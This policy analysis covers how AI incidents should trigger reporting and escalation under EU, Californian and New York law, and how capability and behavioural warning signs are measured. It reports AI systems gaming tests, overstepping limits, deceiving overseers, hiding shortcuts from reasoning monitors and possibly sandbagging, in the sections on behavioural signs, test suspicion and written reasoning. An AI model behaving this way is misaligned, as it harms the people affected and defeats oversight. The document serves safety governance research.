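In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published separate definitions of AI incidents and AI hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which makes it close to what safety engineers call a precursor. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD had earlier found that laws and databases differed on whether near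 misses count and whether harm must have occurred.

### What developers must report

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Start date of 2 August 2026 in the original Act; the European Commission later proposed delaying the main high-risk rules |
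| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, if they have signed | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Voluntary, but the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
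| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to report any "serious incident". Article 3(49) limits this to four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues call the last a partial exception to the rule that harm must come first. A hiring system that unfairly rejects women infringes their rights even if no applicant can show what she lost. But the system has already wronged someone by the time the provider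 must report, so all four are lagging triggers.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Signatories must report a breach even if it has injured no one, so this trigger can work before harm occurs.

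California's law applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10^26 operations. It was the first American law on the safety of such models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute:

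- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

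New York has adopted the same four triggers in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but its deadline is much tighter, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period can start as soon as a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay the report until an investigation ends.

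### The trigger for deception

Of the four American triggers, only the clause on deception doesn't require harm. A model that switches off the software that records its actions has disabled a barrier, even if it does nothing dangerous afterward, so reporting this gives the authorities a leading indicator.

Two conditions narrow the clause. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to test less. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but there is no numerical threshold for this, so developers with the same evidence may report differently. If a coding model deletes a log to hide a failed test, for example, one company could defensibly report it as an early sign that the model will escape its controls, while another could defensibly treat it as a minor fault that has nothing to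 do with mass deaths.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, although it also looks like an early trigger. If a thief copies the weights of a model that could help to design a virus, lives may be in danger at once, but on a literal reading the developer need not report the theft until it has resulted in death or injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, gives the example of a developer who detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon and must tell the police immediately. Under the final text, the developer seems to have that duty only after the weapon has caused harm.

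California collects some leading information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law sets no level of risk at which the state must respond, so these indicators have no trigger attached. These developers must also publish the capability thresholds they use, but each developer chooses its own.

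Outsiders will have to wait to judge how well the triggers work, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only companies above the revenue threshold face fines, of up to $1 million, for failing to do so.

### How harm became a condition

California's bill originally had more early triggers. The table compares the final law with a July 2025 draft, described in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

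| Event | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
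| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident |

According to the committee's September analysis, the changes lawmakers made to address opposition included narrowing some triggers to incidents that "actually result in harm."

Much of that opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups, including TechNet, had asked lawmakers in July to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. They argued that a developer can't report what happens inside systems that other companies have modified and now run. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, objected to the bill's definition of catastrophic risk because it feared that companies would face investigations over what a model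 might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the narrowed bill, though in its letter it praised the law's transparency rules and did not discuss the harm condition.

New York's bill changed in a similar way. In an earlier version published by the New York State Senate, a "safety incident" had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but it didn't have to hurt anyone. It could be the theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model, a model acting without a user's request, or the critical failure of a technical or administrative control. The last was the kind of barrier trigger that safety engineers recommend.

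Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, kept the 72-hour deadline.

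The critics' concerns about vagueness and volume were reasonable. "Unauthorised access" to weights might include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and a small state office that receives hundreds of such reports could overlook a real theft. A death is also much easier to establish than a materially higher risk, which matters to a company that could be fined $1 million.

But the argument from certainty doesn't work for theft. A developer can often establish that someone has copied its weights. The harm condition makes reporting depend instead on what the thief did with them, which the developer often can't find out. If thieves copy a model in March and use it to attack a hospital in November, the July draft would have required a report within 15 days of the developer discovering the theft. The final law requires no report until somebody has been injured and the developer has learned of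 the connection. Lawmakers could have avoided most of the trivial reports by dropping "access" and keeping confirmed theft as a trigger.

### Eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, wrote their own set of criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors work through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If not, they discard it.
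2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, they discard it.
3. Has a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen its weights, or has its developer lost control? If so, they escalate immediately.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, they assess the group as a whole.
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
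6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

Severe harm that crosses borders triggers escalation. A near miss, or a lesser incident that matters to other countries, triggers an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help.

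The third criterion does not require proof of harm. It is modeled on the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which a government must report even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a single case is strong evidence that something has gone badly wrong, and waiting for a second would give the virus time to spread. For many other outbreaks, governments answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must report the event if at least two answers are yes.

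Gomez and colleagues think escalation before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting damage. The second condition seems too strict, since the burden of filing a report is small compared with the deaths that a stolen model could contribute to.

### Ten incidents

The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking whether the evidence available at each stage would have led to escalation. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

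| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severity of the whole group |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
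| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate | Severity of the whole group |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | A wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
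| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Related incidents across borders, with irreversible harm |
| A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Related incidents across borders, with irreversible harm |

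The criteria worked best for the spying campaign, a distinct and serious event in which AI's role was clear. The discarded cases show more about the criteria's weaknesses. In the ricin case, the question about AI's role came before the immediate trigger for weapons, so that trigger never applied. Discarding the case may still be right, since police can investigate a poisoning plot without an international AI body. But the framework cannot put an incident on hold while developers check whether the suspects used their models.

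In the shooting case, OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations. If so, the indicator worked but the company failed to escalate. A framework that covers only harm caused by AI will miss failures of this kind.

The two cases escalated for the severity of their grouped harms are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues write that the grouped harms were severe enough to escalate, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of the severity scale. The scale doesn't describe psychological distress or loss of dignity well, and it makes no allowance for victims who are children or already ill. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining them. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended more on the assessors' view that the harm was plainly severe than on the written thresholds.

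The study can't show how accurate the criteria are, because the same team wrote them, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, with no independent answer key. The team picked cases to cover different kinds of risk and included few ordinary ones, so the results are little help in estimating false alarms. The two Russian cases also overlap, since they share an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Even ten correct answers on ten randomly chosen incidents would be compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The team acknowledges that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might disagree, and suggests exercises with a wider range of participants.

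A walkthrough is better suited to finding gaps in existing laws, because one realistic case that a rule would miss is enough to show a gap.

### What the laws would miss

Gomez and colleagues found four such gaps in the EU and Californian rules. One is the requirement for confirmed harm in cases such as weight theft. They describe California's condition as death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. The definition that governs incident reports leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than they describe. If thieves used a stolen model to take $500 million from bank customers, the theft clause wouldn't apply because nobody was injured, and the loss would be too small to count as catastrophic.

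Assessing incidents one at a time leaves another gap. Suppose a flaw leads copies of a model, acting without supervision, to steal $20 million from each of 60 companies. The total is $1.2 billion, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes near California's $1 billion threshold. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" might have covered all 60 thefts together. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had correctly complained that this phrase greatly expanded the bill's scope, but the wider scope would have been useful in this example.

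The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that have the same root cause and assess their combined effect, which shows how much damage one fault has done. A single firm can do this from its own records, but it is harder for AI because the same weakness may affect models from several developers who don't share their data.

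Some thresholds are also hard to apply. Before a developer can report an infringement of fundamental rights, someone has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one and look for signs of one in the developer's data. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend choosing measurable substitutes before an incident happens. DORA's thresholds include an outage of more than 24 hours and effects on more than 10% of users, both of which staff can check quickly.

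California's thresholds for catastrophic harm are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below the thresholds. This is a fair criticism of the catastrophic-harm trigger but not of the whole law, because one injury is enough to trigger it when a developer loses control of a model or someone steals the model's weights.

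### Harms that never stop

The remaining gap is harms that have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's beliefs, in fewer than one in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither the existence of such harm nor a distinct incident works as a trigger for escalation, because the harm is always present and never takes the form of a distinct incident.

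Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. Financial firms already do this with fraud, which they can't eliminate, by escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, before they could set thresholds.

The order matters because the definitions could easily affect the figures more than chance does. With 500,000 cases a week, random variation would typically move the count by only about 700. But if OpenAI improved its detection software to catch 10% more of these conversations, the count would rise by 50,000 without any user being worse off. A trigger would need a fixed counting method, or a period when the company runs the old and new methods side by side.

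As with aviation's alert levels, a baseline that follows recent figures can make a high level of harm look normal, so regulators would also need a fixed upper limit. To set one, they would have to decide how many people in crisis they would accept, which is probably harder than the statistical work.

Developers hold most of the data for such a system but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report what they find. That is a good argument for compulsory reporting, though it would not catch every case. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors identified the Russian influence campaigns from outside evidence, and Gomez and colleagues concluded that even pooling every developer's data would not have revealed them.

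## Can early signs of danger in AI be measured?

Developers and government testers look for danger in AI models well before the law requires anyone to report harm. They use two kinds of leading indicator. One is what a model can do, such as help an attacker break into computer systems. The other is how a model behaves when people test or use it, such as whether it lies to them or enters systems without permission.

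### Thresholds for ability

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The largest developers test new models against their thresholds, which they publish in documents called safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

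The second rule makes sense because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. By mid-August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a new model, Astra, having rated its earlier models only High. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that these two developments had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containing models during training.

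OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry and for the ability to improve AI, as the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Reaching Critical, the top threshold, placed conditions on the release but did not stop it, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met those conditions. By then, the company was also rewriting the framework that set these thresholds.

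Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching its first thresholds for helping with cyberattacks and giving dangerous biological information. It also could not rule out a third threshold, for the potential to undermine human oversight. Google added safeguards in response.

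| Developer | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches High | No release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI | A model in development reaches Critical | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google | Testers cannot rule out that a model is approaching a threshold | Extra safeguards, in the case of Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, original policy | A model is about to reach the next capability level | Put the matching safeguards in place first, or pause |

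OpenAI and Google both escalated because they could not rule out the danger, rather than waiting to prove it. This makes them less likely to miss a real one. But as models improve, testers may become unable to rule out any danger, and a trigger that every new model sets off no longer helps anyone distinguish between them.

Anthropic's first policy had the clearest link between measurement and action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of ability, listed the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. One threshold it set out in March 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic published a substantially different version that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic admitted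 that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

Anthropic's November tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how ambiguous such measurements can be. In a biology exercise, teams of experts wrote reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. By contrast, a chemical company that allows no overdue inspections knows in advance that a single one would breach its limit.

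The same post disputes Anthropic's decision on a threshold for AI autonomy. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. METR's figure concerned a somewhat stronger internal model, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. Still, two well-informed parties looked at similar evidence and could not agree on whether the threshold had been crossed, a disagreement that setting it in advance is supposed to prevent.

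### How firm are the commitments?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

One proposal for a good trigger uses two measurements, one of the risk and one of the safeguards. If the risk reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching one, and if they can't, the company pauses. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can solve half of a set of hard hacking tasks, its filters must block 99% of harmful requests in testing. Anyone could then check whether the company had met its commitment.

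Few of the commitments were that definite. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so one careless company could loosen the threshold for the rest.

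These scores are for written promises, and a company with a vague framework may still act sensibly. The scoring also involved judgement and predates Anthropic's 2026 policy. But immature science can't explain all of the weakness, because a company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

A government could set the thresholds itself instead of leaving them to developers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building them into China's emergency system, which has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. Tests for dangerous abilities would provide the warning, and each level would have safeguards planned in advance. Developers would find it harder to change thresholds set by the state. But officials would still depend on the same tests and would have to decide how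 far to trust them.

### Signs in behaviour

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has counted how often models break the rules of its cybersecurity tests, in which they must find a hidden string of text by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried forbidden routes without being prompted to. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, so a capability score cannot replace a measure of behaviour.

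AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a trigger threshold, but not that it is below one. All five models would have crossed a 5% threshold however many attempts the monitor missed, but nobody could be sure that any of them was below a 20% threshold.

In July 2026 AISI saw worse behaviour in a cybersecurity challenge it had given Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

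AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests without waiting for a better estimate. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. For conduct this serious, the trigger can be the event itself, as an unexplained freeze in the pipework might be at a chemical plant. The incident was an early sign of what the model might do in wider use, but the response came late for the people the incident had already affected.

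### Seven indicators and five warning levels

Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* combines behavioural signs in one scheme, which it adapts from the way intelligence agencies warn of coming threats. It has seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating vulnerable users or the people in charge of the system
- deception
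- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations that differ from training
- drifting away from the intended behaviour over time

What people have seen, and where, then determines the warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
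| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work, and harm on a large scale |

From Level 2 upward, the scheme relies largely on incidents in systems that people already use, so its indicators are lagging. The one exception is that research findings can raise the level to 2 without any incident. The early incidents may be precursors, since the criteria include measurable harm only from Level 4 upward, but they occur after the developer has released the model, when it is too late to withhold it.

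That exception probably already applies. The institute says all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems. If so, the world should be at Level 2 or higher by the institute's definitions, and the two lowest levels are now of little use for AI as a whole. They might still help a developer classify a single new model.

Sorting evidence by where it arose also gives odd results. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 points to Level 1 because it took place in a controlled test, even though the model acted against real people. A harmless lie to one customer would point to Level 2 because it would count as an incident in use.

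Level 4's rule for combining signals calls for three of seven indicators, but the indicators overlap. A model that lied to its operators to avoid being shut down could show scheming, deception and self-preservation in one act, so the three signs would not be independent. The institute's wording also does not make clear whether someone declaring Level 4 would need to find all four of its features or just one.

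The institute has left specific countermeasures to later publications. The scheme can describe how worried people should be, but it won't commit anyone to act until someone attaches a response to each level.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a pressure gauge gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is in the room. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers one test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

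A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure of it, and neither suspicion nor certainty shows that it behaved differently as a result. But when a model suspects a test, testers can't assume that its good behaviour will carry over to ordinary use. Suppose they run a model 1,000 times and see no misconduct. By the rule of three, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and the testers set them aside, only 40 would remain, and the upper limit would rise to about 7%. Those 40 runs would be too few to show that the rate was below a trigger set at 1%. That would take about 300 runs in which the model did not suspect a test, and to get them the testers would have to run it about 7,500 times.

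Even in some of those 300 runs, the model may have suspected a test without writing so. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Capability thresholds have the same weakness. Anthropic also warned that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone told it to or of its own accord. A score below the threshold might then understate the model's abilities, and the developer would release it with fewer safeguards than it needs.

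Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is sound advice for anyone designing a trigger, because otherwise any alarm could be dismissed on the grounds that the model thought it was in a test.

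### Written reasoning as a gauge

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to check it for signs of trouble. Such a monitor can be a fast trigger. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the monitor can set off automatic safeguards or call in a person before any harm is done. The monitor works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

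Training can easily weaken that link, as Google learned by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of appearing to complete a task without properly doing it. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

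A developer might investigate whenever a model openly discusses shortcuts in more than 50 of every 1,000 runs. A model that did so in 80 would trigger an investigation. After a 61% fall, the count would be about 31, well below the threshold. Part of that fall might be a real improvement, but the developer couldn't tell how much from the count alone. Meanwhile, a monitor that relied on the model's mentions of shortcuts would go from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three.

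Industrial managers can similarly spoil an indicator by rewarding low numbers of incident reports. The remedy in both cases is to avoid such incentives. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so that the text stays useful as evidence. A developer that changes how it trains the reasoning should retest the monitor before trusting an old threshold, much as a plant recalibrates a sensor after working on it.

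Avoiding this mistake won't be enough to keep the gauge accurate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let monitors catch misconduct by AI agents, and finds that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A threshold that worked for last year's model may therefore miss more misconduct by this year's.

### Acting on an imperfect signal

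The tests still have some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores in one of its tests tended to behave better in real use. It also found that models which reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would fear the opposite, and OpenAI found the result somewhat surprising. It suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), AISI also still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

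The usefulness of an imperfect test depends on what people do with the result. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous in some respect, and a test wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| Share of dangerous models the test flags | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 14% | 3.9% |

Even the worst of these tests raises the estimated danger from 5% to 14% when it flags a model, which could easily justify delaying a release for a month of further checks. But a pass on the same test barely lowers the estimate. Developers can therefore use a flag from a weak test as a reason to escalate, while giving a pass very little weight as a reason to relax. A framework that treats a score below the threshold as permission to release instead gives a pass a lot of weight.

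Independent measurement would help most with the ambiguous thresholds. A developer that chooses the test, runs it and judges the result can favour itself at each step, perhaps without noticing. METR's estimate gave outsiders a figure to compare with Anthropic's own judgement, and Google's report has sections on independent testing for cybersecurity, weapons and manipulation risks. Checks inside the companies are rarer. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks no points for internal audit.

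Developers can also combine signals that fail for different reasons. OpenAI uses fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. It argues that the three together give stronger evidence than any one alone. More tests of the same kind would strengthen the evidence less, because a model that recognises one of them as a test may recognise them all. Records of which systems a model entered are a better addition, since they don't depend on what it wrote about its intentions.

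Safety margins allow for the error that remains. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and scores rise by 4 points a month. The developer tests every two months and needs three months to build safeguards, and the test may understate ability by 10 points. The developer should start building safeguards when the measured score reaches 30, because the score could rise by up to 8 points before the next test and 12 more during building, and the model's true ability may already be 10 points higher than measured. If the test is accurate and the model scores exactly 30, the safeguards will be ready four and a half months early. The developer will have spent the money sooner than necessary, but if it had waited for a score of 60, it could have had a dangerous model and no safeguards for five months or more.

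## Which parts of nuclear emergency classification carry over to AI?

Good tests and wide safety margins make it less likely that a developer will lose control of a model, but someone still has to decide what to do if it happens. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and experts had not agreed on the best warning signs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to write emergency plans for AI, with "triggers" for activating them, and to copy the nuclear practice of keeping resident inspectors on site.

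The nuclear scheme has seven main features, and some suit AI much better than others.

| Feature | At a nuclear plant | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Engineers fill in the numbers before any accident | Carries over, though few developers have such criteria for incidents |
| Observable readings | Water levels, temperatures, radiation | Carries over for what a model does, much less for what it intends |
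| A known set of barriers | Cladding, coolant system, containment | Carries over in part; each developer would have to list its own |
| One criterion is enough | Meeting any criterion puts the plant in a class | Carries over for confirmed events, not for raw alarms |
| A time limit | 15 minutes to declare | Carries over only if the developer also notices events quickly |
| A named person who declares | The shift manager | Carries over |
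| Prepared actions for each class | Phone calls, radiation teams, shelter, evacuation | Carries over while the model runs on computers its developer controls |

### Rules written before the event

A shift manager at a nuclear plant must declare an emergency when a reading meets the criteria for one, even if they think the reading is unimportant. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, took over a dormant German wiki. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, people at OpenAI knew about this and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both points may be true, but OpenAI hadn't yet developed criteria for unauthorised activity short of a security breach, so outsiders couldn't tell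 whether it had followed a rule or made a convenient exception.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, fills part of the gap. Any employee can flag a case, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, and that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with others in the field. This is a sensible way to bring cases to senior staff, but it is not yet an escalation trigger, because two leaders with the same facts could reach different decisions.

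One source of criteria could be the developer's own argument that its model is safe. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. Each broad claim in the case, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is supported by narrower claims, which are supported by test results. The developer would then have to report any event that weakens a claim within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose one claim is that the model can't help a non-expert attack the power grid, and the developer finds someone using it to attack a substation. Staff would report the event because it weakens that claim, without having to work out whether it "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, as the OECD's definition of an AI hazard would require.

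Ortega bases this rule on nuclear reporting rules, which require operators to report failed safeguards even when nothing else has gone wrong. In 2024, for example, the operator of a Connecticut plant told the NRC that a secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Such reports are separate from the emergency classes, and many of the faults they cover never lead to an emergency declaration. Under Ortega's rule, a government agency would likewise learn that a safeguard had weakened, but not how serious the danger was.

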